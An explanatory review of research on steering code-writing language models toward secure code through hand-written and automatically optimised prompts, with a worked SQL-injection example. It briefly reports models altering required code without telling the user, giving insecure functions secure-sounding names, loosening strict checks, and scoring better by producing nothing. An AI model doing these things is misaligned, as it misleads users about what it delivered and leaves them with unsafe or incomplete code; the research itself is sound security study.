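# Prompt optimisation for secure code generation, compared with hand-written security prompts

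## How code models produce insecure programs, and how that is measured

Large language models write a growing share of software. Much of that code does what the user asked for but contains security weaknesses, which are mistakes that let an outsider read private data, run commands or crash the program. One way to reduce these weaknesses is to change only the prompt, the text that the model receives, and leave the model as it is. A programmer can write a security prompt by hand, for example by adding "make sure the code is secure" to a request. In prompt optimisation, a program tries out or rewrites many prompts, scores each one on the code that the model produces, and keeps the wording that scores best. How much either approach appears to help depends heavily on how researchers measure security.

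### Where the weaknesses come from

Developers train code models to predict what comes next in a huge collection of existing programs, much of it from public repositories. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), an early study of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, explains that the model therefore produces the most likely continuation of the code it is given, which is not necessarily the best one. If thousands of public programs build a database query carelessly, the careless version is a likely continuation. *PromSec* (Nazzal and Khreishah, 2024) likewise attributes the problem mainly to insecure coding practices in open-source training code.

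Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 unfinished programs, each designed so that a naive completion could contain one particular weakness, and collected 1,689 completed programs from Copilot. About 40% were vulnerable. Among the programs testing for ordinary software weaknesses, 50% of those in C and 38% of those in Python were vulnerable. The unfinished programs were designed to provoke mistakes, so these rates do not measure how much everyday Copilot code was vulnerable in 2021. The team also checked each completed program only for the targeted weakness, and did not check whether it worked.

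A large effect in a single pair of their scenarios suggests that prompts matter. Copilot had to complete a check on whether a web user was a moderator, and 11 of its 22 completions contained passwords or similar credentials written directly into the code. The team then followed good practice by adding a few lines to the unfinished program to load the database credentials from outside the code, and only 1 of 22 completions had the flaw. Pearce and colleagues suspected that good practice tends to appear near other good practice in the training data, so that following it in the prompt makes the model more likely to follow it in the completion.

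Current models still copy vulnerable code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents (models that edit files and run commands on their own) on tasks from real projects with known vulnerabilities. Security experts reviewed 120 of the failed attempts. GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability, and sometimes loosened a strict check. Of the six agents, Claude Fable 5 reproduced code word for word most often.

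Memorised code is only part of the explanation. Across the six agents, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks produced code that was both working and secure, compared with 0.7% of attempts at tasks where the danger was revealing information to the wrong person. Wu and colleagues think this is because checking the length of an array is part of careful programming, so a good model does it unasked, while which data a web page may reveal is a policy that the request never stated.

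### A lookup that works and leaks

Researchers need common names for these mistakes. Most use the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, in which every type of weakness has a number. A "CWE" is one entry in it. MITRE's *CWE-89* is the entry for SQL injection, where SQL is the language in which programs address a database. The weakness arises when a program assembles a database command from outside input and fails to neutralise characters that can change the command's meaning. Here is a Python function, adapted from MITRE's example, that looks up a user's notes by title:

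```python
def find_notes(db, owner, title):
    query = ("SELECT * FROM notes WHERE owner = '" + owner
             + "' AND title = '" + title + "'")
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

If Maria searches for `groceries`, the database looks for notes whose owner is `maria` and whose title is `groceries`, and returns them. Now suppose she types this as the title instead:

```
x' OR 'a'='a
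```

The apostrophe after `x` closes the quoted title early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. The condition becomes `owner = 'maria' AND title = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`. SQL evaluates AND before OR, and `'a'='a'` is always true, so every row satisfies the condition and Maria receives everybody's notes.

A typical functional test would miss this. It would store a few notes for two users, search for one by title, and pass because the search returns the right note. Only a tester who happened to try a title like "O'Reilly" would notice a problem, because the apostrophe breaks the command's syntax and the search crashes.

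The repair is a parameterised query, which has placeholders where the values go:

```python
def find_notes(db, owner, title):
    query = "SELECT * FROM notes WHERE owner = ? AND title = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (owner, title)).fetchall()
```

The database now receives the command and the values separately. It treats Maria's odd string as a title, finds no note with that title, and returns nothing. Python's *gh-95271*, a revision of the manual for its SQLite module, warns against assembling queries from strings and recommends placeholders. A model's training data therefore probably contains many examples of both versions.

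Larger programs fail in the same way. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the agent Kimi-K3 had to write a Java class that imports an archive of settings files. It wrote 207 lines, compiled the project, wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug they exposed. The finished class passed all 14 of the benchmark's functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read the uploaded files with a parser whose default setting allows a file to specify which kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the safe setting in the same library and passed all the tests.

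### Static analysers, exploit tests and human reviewers

The fastest way to judge the security of code is with a static analyser, a tool that flags suspect patterns without running the code. Studies in this field often use Bandit, CodeQL, Semgrep and SpotBugs. An analyser can check thousands of programs in little time, which makes its results a convenient score for an automatic search, but it can flag safe code and miss real vulnerabilities.

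Bandit, a free analyser for Python, has a rule called *B608* that flags any SQL-like string that a program builds by joining or formatting pieces. The rule catches the first version of `find_notes`. It also flags `"SELECT title FROM " + TABLE` when `TABLE` is a fixed name that no outsider can influence, which is a false alarm. Bandit's developers allow for such cases by giving the rule's findings low confidence.

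Analysers often miss flaws because they are given only part of a program. In *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, an issue on CodeQL's public GitHub tracker, a user complained that CodeQL had not flagged an SQL string in a Python file. A reply explained that the code only created and returned the string and never sent it to a database, so CodeQL had no dangerous step to report. Models often generate such fragments. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of Copilot programs in which manual inspection found the targeted weakness four times as often as CodeQL did.

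Studies that use an analyser usually report a weakness rate, which can mean either the share of programs flagged or the average number of findings per program. If one program in ten has ten findings and the other nine have none, the share flagged is 10% and the average is 1.0 findings per program. A prompt can improve one figure without changing the other.

An exploit test runs the program and attacks it. For `find_notes`, the test would store a note belonging to a second user, call the function as Maria with the malicious title, and fail the program if it returned the second user's note. The test checks what the program does, so it doesn't flag a fixed table name. But it covers only the attacks that somebody thought to write, so Santos de Moura and colleagues use "secure" to mean only that the code passed a set of targeted tests.

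The tests themselves can be flawed. Wu and colleagues found that many tests in an existing collection inspected the program's text, so a program could sometimes pass by including the right comments. They rewrote the tests and accepted a new set only if the known vulnerable version of the project passed the functional tests and failed the security test, while the repaired version passed both.

Human reviewers can judge flaws that no pattern or scripted attack captures. Pearce and colleagues marked some scenarios by hand for this reason, including one for a web page meant to show only the last four digits of a user's social security number. Expert reading is slow and expensive, and its results depend on the reviewers' rules. In the Copilot study, a program counted as vulnerable only if it definitely contained the weakness. If Copilot assembled an SQL string unsafely but stopped before the line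 that would send it to the database, the team marked the program as safe. Counting such programs as vulnerable would have produced a higher figure.

### Why one program must pass both checks

Security on its own is easy to achieve. As Wu and colleagues point out, an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test. Separate averages for function and security do not solve the problem either. Take 100 generated programs with these made-up counts:

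| | Passes security check | Fails security check |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes functional tests** | 35 | 35 |
| **Fails functional tests** | 25 | 5 |

Users want programs that both work and are secure. If 35 out of 100 programs meet both conditions, a report that gives separate averages of 70% working and 60% secure would not show this, because the same averages are compatible with anything from 30 to 60 such programs.

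Now suppose that a new security prompt turns 20 of the working but insecure programs into empty stubs. The share of programs that pass the security check rises from 60% to 80%. The share of working programs that are insecure, which Santos de Moura and colleagues call the conditional vulnerability rate, also improves, falling from 50% to 30%. But the user has the same 35 secure, working programs as before and has lost 20 insecure ones that worked. The secure-and-functional rate, the share of programs that pass both the functional tests and the security check, stays at 35%.

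Santos de Moura and colleagues use a version of this rate that allows for repeated attempts. Suppose a model writes n programs for one task, and b of them pass both checks. The chance that a random selection of k of those programs includes at least one that passes both is

func-sec@k = 1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The researchers then average the result over all tasks. With n = 10 and b = 2, the value is 0.20 for one attempt and 0.53 for three, so figures for different values of k are not comparable. The case k = 1, where the formula reduces to b/n, describes a developer who accepts the first answer.

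Models have improved considerably by this measure. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models, most of them from the last two years, on 119 short tasks. In each of the seven model families, the newest flagship produced more code that was both working and secure than the oldest did. No family eliminated the gap between how often its code worked and how often it was also secure. With one attempt per task, the gap among the newest flagships ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

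Wu and colleagues' results from the same month, October 2026, look much worse. The six agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of their 450 tasks, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Santos de Moura and colleagues asked for single functions, whereas Wu and colleagues started from real vulnerabilities, favoured those with long and scattered fixes, and made the agent rebuild a whole source tree in a third of the tasks. The 25.1% is therefore a score on hard cases, not an estimate for code in general. The requests in both experiments did not mention security.

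### Where a prompt can act

Changing the prompt is one of several ways to make generated code more secure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies on improving generated code and sorts the techniques by stage. Some techniques train the model on examples of secure code or reward it for writing secure code. This requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *SecureForge* that such training shuts out developers who can reach a commercial model only over the internet, and that it can degrade the model's coding ability. Constrained decoding acts while the model is writing, by restricting or reweighting its choice of each next fragment of text. Other methods scan the finished program and send it back to the model for repair, which takes extra computation every time. A prompt acts before the model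 writes any code. It works with any model that accepts text, and once somebody has found a good prompt, using it adds little to the cost of a request. However, it doesn't guarantee secure code, because the model can still produce the unsafe query.

A request for code usually includes a task and may include an instruction. The task describes what the program should do, such as "return the user's notes with a given title". The instruction describes how the model should write it, such as "write secure Python code and use parameterised queries". Many products also have a system prompt, which is an instruction that the developer places before every user request and that the user normally doesn't see. An optimiser can rewrite any of the three. An improved system prompt can be reused for all tasks, whereas the task description has to be rewritten for each program.

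Prompts also differ in form. Discrete prompts, which include all hand-written security prompts, consist of ordinary words, so a person can read them and paste them into any model. Soft prompts are sequences of number vectors, learned in training, that are fed to the model in place of words. Learning and using them requires access to the model's internals. Nazzal and Khreishah knew of one earlier attempt at prompt optimisation for secure code, and they named this requirement as its main drawback because it ruled out proprietary models such as GPT.

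## Experiments comparing hand-written security prompts

*Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2025) compared seven prompts on the same tasks, using models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI has long since replaced those models, so the figures are out of date. The experiment still matters because later researchers reused its prompts and tasks, and treated its most successful technique as the standard to beat.

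### Seven prompts on 150 tasks

Tony and colleagues began with a literature search in October 2023. From 358 search results and follow-up references, they found 13 papers describing 15 prompting techniques. They left out automated prompt optimisation because it needs a different experimental set-up. Nine of the 15 techniques require the user to show the model sample tasks with good answers. The team catalogued these but did not test them, because they thought it unrealistic to expect ordinary developers to have secure examples. They also dropped a technique that repeats a request until the answer stops changing, because the answers never settled.

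From the remaining techniques they wrote seven prompts, each containing the task:

- The baseline asks for Python code and does not mention security.
- The "naive-secure" prompt adds the single word "secure".
- The "CWE-specific" prompt also lists measures against the weakness that the task is likely to provoke, such as validating every input.
- The "comprehensive" prompt asks for code that avoids the top weaknesses in the CWE, without listing them.
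- The persona prompt tells the model to act as a software security expert.
- The step-by-step prompt asks the model to reason first, then sends the reasoning back and asks for the final code.
- Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI) asks the model to criticise its own code and then improve it.

The tasks came from LLMSecEval, a set of 150 short plain-English descriptions that Tony and others derived from Pearce and colleagues' unfinished Copilot programs. Like those programs, the descriptions are designed to provoke mistakes. They cover 18 of the 25 entries on MITRE's 2021 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses.

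Each model wrote one program per task and prompt, with its randomness setting at zero. One researcher read every program, gave the model a second chance if the program did not do the task or left part of it unfinished, and discarded the program if the second attempt also fell short. For each prompt, between 120 and 149 of the 150 Python programs remained. The team scanned them with Bandit, and also with CodeQL to check the results. They also had GPT-4 write C programs for the 67 tasks that did not involve web development. The table gives the average number of findings per program.

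| Prompt | GPT-3, Bandit | GPT-3.5, Bandit | GPT-4, Bandit | GPT-4, CodeQL | GPT-4 in C, CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Naive-secure | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| CWE-specific | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Comprehensive | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Persona | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Step-by-step | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
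| RCI | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

RCI did best on GPT-4, where it cut Bandit's findings per program by 65%. Tony and colleagues emphasise the larger fall in findings per line of code, 78%. But the RCI programs averaged 40 lines and the baseline programs 17, so findings per line would fall even if each program had just as many weaknesses. The choice of measure matters even more for GPT-3, where RCI cut findings by 72% per line but only 25% per program. The per-program figure is more useful because a user needs one program per task, however long it is.

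Most of the improvement on GPT-4 came from a single setting. Flask, a popular Python library for web applications, has a debug mode that can let a visitor run code on the server. Bandit reported this problem 54 times in the baseline programs and 3 times in the RCI programs, while total findings fell from 109 to 38. The fix is to change `debug=True` to `debug=False`. RCI also reduced findings of hard-coded passwords from 21 to 5. With either prompt, Bandit reported 20 cases of command injection, in which a program passes outside input to the operating system as part of a command. One of the tasks requires this risky design, because the model must search a system file by running a command that contains the user's input.

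Some prompts changed little except the appearance of the code. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 often gave functions names such as `secure_ping()` but left their contents unchanged. When GPT-3.5 had to copy a value from one variable to another, a security prompt led it to hash the value first, even though hashing wasn't part of the task.

### One round of criticism and improvement

The earlier `find_notes` example can illustrate how RCI works. The replies here are invented, but the requests follow Tony and colleagues' wording.

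1. The programmer asks for secure Python code that looks up a user's notes by title. The model returns the version that joins the title into an SQL string.
2. A second request contains this code and the instruction "Review the following answer and find security problems with it". The model replies that an apostrophe in the title could end the quoted text early and change the command.
3. A third request contains both the code and the criticism, and asks the model to improve the code accordingly. The model returns the version with placeholders.

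An ordinary request takes one call to the model, while one round of RCI takes three. Each further round adds two, so n rounds take 1 + 2n calls. The prompts also get longer, because the second includes the code and the third includes both the code and the criticism. Tony and colleagues describe their RCI as a single round in one passage and mention two rounds in another, so they needed either three or five calls per task.

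The programmer doesn't have to know which weakness to look for, but any flaw the model misses in the second step will probably remain after the third. Models do seem able to detect some of their own mistakes. Tony and colleagues found programs in which the model had written a hard-coded password and added a comment warning against hard-coded passwords.

### A one-sentence reminder

In *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models*, Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with more repetition. They took 202 Python tasks from LLMSecEval and SecurityEval and generated ten programs for each combination of task and prompt at the models' default randomness. They counted a program as vulnerable only if the analysers Semgrep and CodeQL both found the weakness that the task was meant to provoke.

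On GPT-4o, the best single-call prompt was a prefix telling the model that it is "a developer who is very security-aware" and avoids weaknesses. It reduced the share of vulnerable programs from 7.4% to 3.3%, a fall of 56%. One round of RCI, which takes two extra calls, reduced the share to 2.6%, and combining RCI with the prefix reduced it to 2.3%.

The same one-sentence prefix looks much less effective by another of the team's measures, which counts everything that either analyser found. On GPT-4o, the prefix reduced the average from 1.27 to 1.09 findings per program (14%), while RCI reduced it to 0.40 (69%).

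Requiring two analysers to agree avoids false alarms but misses many vulnerable programs. When Bruni and colleagues told GPT-4o to write the weakness on purpose, only 18.8% of its programs counted as vulnerable. The 7.4% figure is therefore useful for comparing prompts but is a poor estimate of how often GPT-4o writes insecure code. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) tested seven models on 81 of the LLMSecEval tasks, used CodeQL and GPT-4o to judge the results, and reported that at least 73% of the programs were vulnerable.

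GPT-3.5 responded differently to the reminders. Bruni and colleagues tried thirteen wordings that needed only one call, and none clearly helped. The worst, which asked for comments explaining the security measures, increased the share of vulnerable programs by 31%. RCI still reduced the share of vulnerable programs, by about 25% after one round and 42% after three.

Bruni and colleagues also tested whether security prompts stop code from working, using GPT-4o-mini on the HumanEval programming exercises. The model solved 86.8% of them on the first attempt without a security prompt, 86.7% with the prefix, and about 77% after RCI. Because these exercises were separate from the security tasks, the experiment does not show how often code was both secure and functional. In a chat program the team built, RCI often delayed answers by more than ten seconds and made them wordy. The team recommended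 the prefix and considered RCI impractical for most uses.

### An engineer who keeps asking

In practice, programmers can review generated code and prompt the assistant again. Götz and Schaad (2024) tested this approach in *You still have to study* by building a small web application for personal notes in Python and JavaScript with each of four assistants. A programmer with a degree in information security and one or two years of experience checked the code for 17 types of weakness. Whenever the code fell short, the researchers asked for a "secure" version. If that failed, they added a hint, then more hints, and finally full instructions. They wrote 117 prompts. The table shows the share of the 17 weaknesses for which the programmer accepted the code as secure.

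| Assistant and language | First answer | After asking for "secure" code | After one hint | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, JavaScript | 71% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT, Python | 71% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Copilot, JavaScript | 47% | 71% | 88% | 100% |
| Copilot, Python | 65% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| CodeWhisperer, JavaScript | 47% | 53% | 71% | 100% |
| CodeWhisperer, Python | 35% | 41% | 59% | 94% |
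| CodeLlama, JavaScript | 47% | 59% | 88% | 94% |
| CodeLlama, Python | 41% | 76% | 94% | 100% |

Copilot's first Python code was open to SQL injection because it joined user input into its SQL commands. Asking it to interact "securely" with the database was enough to make it use placeholders. The same kind of general request did not change the code from Amazon's CodeWhisperer, which used a different approach only when the prompt mentioned parameters. To write that hint, a user would already have to know the solution.

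The model therefore reached its near-perfect final scores with help from an engineer who knew what was wrong. The procedure also stopped as soon as the engineer was satisfied. Götz and Schaad did not test whether asking again without a hint would have worked as often.

At least one of the verdicts looks doubtful. The application saves a note in a file named after its title, so a title containing `../` can make it write outside the intended folder. Copilot's JavaScript code had this flaw, known as path traversal, and Copilot tried to fix it only when the prompt named it. The line that Götz and Schaad present as the repair calls a function that resolves any `../` steps in a path. This alone does not keep the file in the folder, so the flaw remains unless other code checks the title first.

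Asking for security can even introduce a problem. To protect the JavaScript version against forged requests from other websites, every assistant at some point used csurf, a package its developers had discontinued in 2022 because of serious security flaws.

### Looking up the right guidance

Security hints help, but someone has to know which hint to give for each task. A program can do this by searching a library of security advice for relevant entries and adding them to the prompt. The advice then has to be written only once and can be reused for later tasks.

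Tony, Iannone and Scandariato (2025), in *Retrieve, Refine, or Both?*, compiled 320 guidelines from MITRE's descriptions of weaknesses and CodeQL's recommendations. They split long passages into single pieces of advice, rewrote them in a standard form, and added a condition saying when each applies. For example, the advice to check both the content and the metadata of uploaded files applies only to programs that accept files. For each task, their program retrieved the ten most relevant guidelines.

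The experiment used 221 unfinished Python programs with GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V2.5. Even the baseline prompt asked for secure code, which makes it a harder comparison than a prompt that never mentions security. The retrieved guidelines made the code about as secure as two rounds of RCI, in a fifth of the time and with 1/22 of the tokens (the fragments of text that providers bill for). The difference in tokens is probably so large because two rounds of RCI take five calls instead of one, and the later calls repeat the code and the criticism. Combining the guidelines with RCI produced the most secure code and cost slightly more than RCI alone.

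*SecCoder* (2024) describes a program that retrieves an example of secure code, rather than advice, from collections of 596 and 63 programs. This makes worked examples practical because the developer no longer has to supply them. Tony, Iannone and Scandariato object that such a collection cannot cover every kind of task and language. They could not compare the two methods directly because SecCoder's data and implementation were not available. *RESCUE* (2025) combines guidelines with examples and prompts the model to consider whether they apply before using them.

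According to *MACGen* (2026), the 320 guidelines are relevant but broad, so the model must decide which ones apply and how. MACGen adds a step that rewrites the retrieved advice to fit the program in question. The system in *SCGAgent* (2025) drafts the program, predicts its likely weaknesses, looks up hand-written guidelines for them, and revises the code separately for each relevant guideline. Each revision needs another call, so this approach loses much of the saving over RCI.

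### Tests published in 2026

Experiments from 2026 differ on how much security instructions help. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) reports that they lowered vulnerability rates for every model it covers, by up to 45% for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 37% for Qwen3-4B, which improved least. The instructions were less reliable when security conflicted with the requested function, with regressions in up to 19% of cases.

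In *Broken by Default* (2026), a system prompt asking for good security practice had a much smaller effect, reducing the average share of vulnerable programs across five models from 64.8% to 60.8%. The experiment had only 50 tasks per model, so one program changes a model's result by two percentage points. With the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B wrote one more vulnerable program and GPT-4o wrote four fewer. The prompt hardly changed how often any model made mistakes in allocating memory.

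Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, tested five system prompts on 424 Python tasks with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o produced no usable code for 338 of the tasks. Adding rules about style and format reduced this number to 44. Bandit or CodeQL flagged 76.3% of GPT-4o's programs with these rules alone, and between 72.0% and 72.6% with the three prompts that also asked for secure code. Naming well-known security standards made no difference. However, the share of findings that Bandit rated as severe fell from 20.8% to 13.6% with the most elaborate prompt.

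Refusals can make a prompt look better than it is. Under that prompt, the number of Llama programs that Bandit flagged fell from 279 to 176, but the number of tasks for which Llama produced no valid code rose from 51 to 150. Among the valid programs, the share that either analyser flagged fell only from 75% to 65%.

The choice of tasks probably explains part of the small effect on GPT-4o. Some tasks explicitly require an unsafe construct, such as Python's `eval()`, which runs text as code. A program that follows the request is therefore likely to fail the security check. Urmi and colleagues examined 15 tasks by hand and found that GPT-4o removed or replaced a required construct in 3 of them without security instructions, and in 9 or 10 with them. It made these changes without notifying the user, though many users would welcome them.

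None of these three experiments included RCI, and most of their named models date from 2024 or 2025. Einstein and colleagues tested newer GPT models and found that analysers still flagged more than 13% of the programs that passed their functional tests, even when a hand-written prompt named the relevant weaknesses.

### Is writing prompts by hand laborious and unreliable?

Tony and colleagues concluded that trying out prompts by hand is inefficient, and suggested automated search instead. For their CWE-specific prompts, they had to identify the likely weakness in each task and summarise MITRE's advice on preventing it, which they call tedious. Götz and Schaad likewise needed a trained engineer to see what was wrong and choose the next hint.

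Hand-written prompts also need testing, because small differences in wording can have effects that are hard to predict. In Bruni and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, telling the model to act as a "security-aware" developer reduced vulnerable programs by 47%, while telling it to act as a software security expert reduced them by 35%. *The Language of Security* (2026), which examines how the grammatical parts of a request affect code from open models, also concludes that phrasing influences security. The testing has to be repeated for each new model. The prefix that worked best on GPT-4o made GPT-3.5's results 8% worse.

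None of these studies measured how many hours people spent writing or improving prompts. The only figure for human time comes from Tony, Iannone and Scandariato, who spent about 70 hours checking whether 2,652 generated programs did what they should. Automated search doesn't remove the need for this checking. The computing can be cheap, and Bruni and colleagues paid 28 dollars to run all their prompts on GPT-4o-mini. Writing prompts by hand plausibly takes more work than automated search, but none of these studies compared the two, and an optimiser also needs people to collect tasks and set up the scoring.

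There is better evidence that hand-written prompts are unreliable. In Tony and colleagues' results, the CWE-specific prompt was the best of the seven on GPT-3 but almost useless on GPT-3.5. The persona prompt was the worst of the security prompts when GPT-4 wrote Python, but tied with RCI for first place when it wrote C. The ranking also changes with the analyser. For GPT-3's Python programs, the naive-secure prompt ranked fifth among the six security prompts under Bandit and first under CodeQL.

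Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because each model wrote only one program per task and prompt, and the differences in findings per line were statistically significant only for GPT-4. RCI ranked more consistently, with the fewest findings per program, or tied for the fewest, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with both analysers and in both languages.

Prompts that used expert knowledge were not always more effective than general ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote 28% fewer vulnerable programs when the prompt described the exact weakness to avoid, a much smaller reduction than with the general "security-aware" prefix.

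This last result also supports hand-writing, because the prefix takes seconds to add and requires no knowledge of security. All thirteen of Bruni and colleagues' single-call wordings helped on GPT-4o-mini, and all six tried on GPT-4o also helped, with reductions of 35% to 56%. They also cite an earlier experiment in which Firouzi and Ghafari asked GPT-3.5 to answer 100 questions about encryption. The number of answers free of security violations rose from 3 to 42 when the prompt asked for a secure solution. The labour argument is thus much stronger against prompts written for a particular task than against a general reminder. Beating a prompt that does not mention security is not enough to show that an optimiser's search was worth running.

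## How a program searches for a better prompt

Bruni and colleagues wrote thirteen single-call prompts by hand and compared them. A prompt optimiser usually has a language model write the candidate prompts, and it can try hundreds of them, using the scores from one round to decide what to try in the next. Researchers developed the best-known methods for tasks such as school mathematics, text classification and question answering, and only later applied them to secure code.

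### The problem to solve

Let p be a prompt, x a coding task, and G(p, x) the program that the model writes when it receives both. Let w count the weaknesses in a program. The aim is to choose the p that

minimises E[w(G(p, x))], subject to P(G(p, x) works) ≥ r

E is the average over the tasks users might bring and over the randomness in the model's answers. P is the share of programs that do what the task asks, and r is the lowest acceptable share, for example the share the model reaches without a security prompt. An optimiser can also maximise the secure-and-functional rate directly, which makes the separate condition unnecessary.

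An optimiser cannot test a prompt on every future task, so it uses a sample. In *Discrete prompt optimization using genetic algorithm for secure Python code generation*, Tony, Pintor and colleagues look for the prompt p that minimises S(Cₚ), where Cₚ is the set of programs the model writes with p for 36 reference tasks and S is a score based on Bandit's findings. Trying 80 prompts on 36 tasks means generating and scanning 2,880 programs. Because trials take time and money, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, define the problem as finding the best prompt possible in at most B trials, where a trial is one scored attempt at one task.

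### Why ordinary gradients are unavailable

Developers train neural networks with gradients. For each number in the network, the gradient shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, so the training program can adjust millions of numbers at once to reduce it. A program can't adjust the words in a prompt by small amounts, because there is no word one per cent of the way from "secure" to "parameterised". The scoring tool, Bandit, runs separately on the finished code, and the training program also can't trace the error backwards through it.

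Most users can't compute a model's gradients. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, point out that people often reach a model through an online interface that hides its internal state. Some older methods use gradients to pick individual words, but they need access to that internal state and produce incoherent prompts.

What remains is trial and error, and the methods differ mainly in how much they tell the model that writes the next prompt.

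### Generating many prompts and keeping the best

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which gives the model very little information.

1. APE gives a language model a few tasks with their correct answers and asks what instruction could have led to them. Repeating the request produces a pool of candidates.
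2. It tries every candidate on a small random sample of tasks and drops the weak ones.
3. It tries the survivors on fresh samples, and scores the last few on the whole training set.

Testing in stages saves money because it uses few trials on bad prompts. On all 24 short language tasks, such as finding rhymes, APE's instructions matched or beat human-written ones. Zhou and colleagues also tried asking for variations on the best candidates and testing those. This improved the pool as a whole, but the top prompt tended to stay the same, so they left the step out by default.

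### Written criticism as a direction

ProTeGi, a program by Pryzant and colleagues, gives the model examples of what went wrong. They tested it on classification, but its steps transfer easily to code. Suppose the current prompt is "Write secure Python code for this task", and the model has again joined a note's title into an SQL string.

1. ProTeGi runs the prompt on a batch of tasks and collects the failures.
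2. It asks a model why the prompt could have led to them. The reply might be that the prompt doesn't explain how to pass values to a database.
3. It asks for a new prompt that fixes this problem. The model might add "and pass all database values through placeholders".
4. It asks for paraphrases of the new prompts, to explore similar wordings.
5. It tests the candidates and takes the best four into the next round.

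Pryzant and colleagues call the criticism a "gradient" by analogy, because it suggests a direction for the change. A real gradient is calculated, whereas the criticism is a guess that may be wrong, which is why the fifth step matters.

To avoid testing every candidate equally, the program can give the next trials to the prompt with the highest value of

Q + c √(log t / N)

where Q is the prompt's estimated score so far, N is the number of trials it has had, t counts the testing steps, and c is a constant. The second term is large for prompts with few trials, so a promising newcomer gets a chance. Statisticians call this a bandit method, after the slot machine; it has nothing to do with the analyser Bandit.

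Across four classification tasks, ProTeGi outperformed prompts that engineers had written in one quick pass by 15.3% on average, and an APE-style search by 3.9%. Performance on the test examples peaked after about three rounds. In one failure, a prompt meant to detect attempts to get around an AI system's protections had missed a question about child-grooming techniques. ProTeGi rewrote the prompt to detect messages related to child grooming, which is a different task. A security prompt revised after a run of SQL failures could become too narrow in the same way.

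### A list of past scores

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OPRO, a method that asks a language model to write a new prompt that scores as high as possible. The model receives the 20 best prompts so far, sorted from worst to best with their scores, and three sample tasks, but no diagnosis of the prompts' failures. In each round, OPRO collects eight new prompts, scores them and updates the list.

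Google's PaLM 2-L answered 71.8% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly with the well-known hand-written prompt "Let's think step by step". OPRO found the prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which raised the score to 80.2%. The new prompt also did better on two other sets of mathematics problems.

The size of that difference would be hard to predict from the wording. In an even stranger case from Yang and colleagues, "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but a sentence that combined it with "step by step" scored only 49.4%, worse than either phrase alone. An optimiser therefore has to test every new wording, however sensible it looks. OPRO runs 200 rounds by default, which can mean testing 1,600 prompts on about 260 problems each, or more than 400,000 answers. Much shorter searches can be nearly as good, though, since "Let's do the math!"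 appeared in the sixth round and scored 78.2% on the training problems.

### Evolving prompts and choosing examples

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, borrow from evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of solutions and breed new ones from the best. EvoPrompt starts with N prompts, some written by people and some by a model. In its simpler version, it picks two parents at random, and prompt i has the probability

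sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)

of selection, where s is the score. A prompt that scores 80 is thus twice as likely to become a parent as one that scores 40. A language model then combines the parents (crossover) and changes some of the wording of the result (mutation). For example, "Write secure Python code" and "Write Python code and validate every input" could produce "Write secure Python code and check all input before using it". Older evolutionary algorithms swap and alter pieces independently, which would turn sentences into nonsense. After producing N new prompts, EvoPrompt keeps the best N of the old and new ones together.

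Across seven language-understanding datasets, the small open model Alpaca-7B averaged 71.1% with hand-written instructions, 73.8% with APE's and 76.3% with EvoPrompt's. EvoPrompt depends on its starting prompts because the model that combines them sees no sample tasks. When Yang and colleagues tested it on the school mathematics problems, starting from two generic sentences, it made the results worse.

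A prompt can also contain worked examples, but Tony and colleagues objected that ordinary developers are unlikely to have secure ones. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, describe an optimiser called MIPRO that makes its own. It runs the starting prompt on the training tasks and saves high-scoring answers as examples. A model then writes several candidate instructions, based on a summary of the tasks and some of the saved answers. Finally, MIPRO searches for the best combination of instruction and examples. Ten instructions and ten sets of examples make 100 combinations, so it tests a few on small batches of tasks and uses a statistical model to predict which others are promising. It periodically tests the best combinations so far on the full training set.

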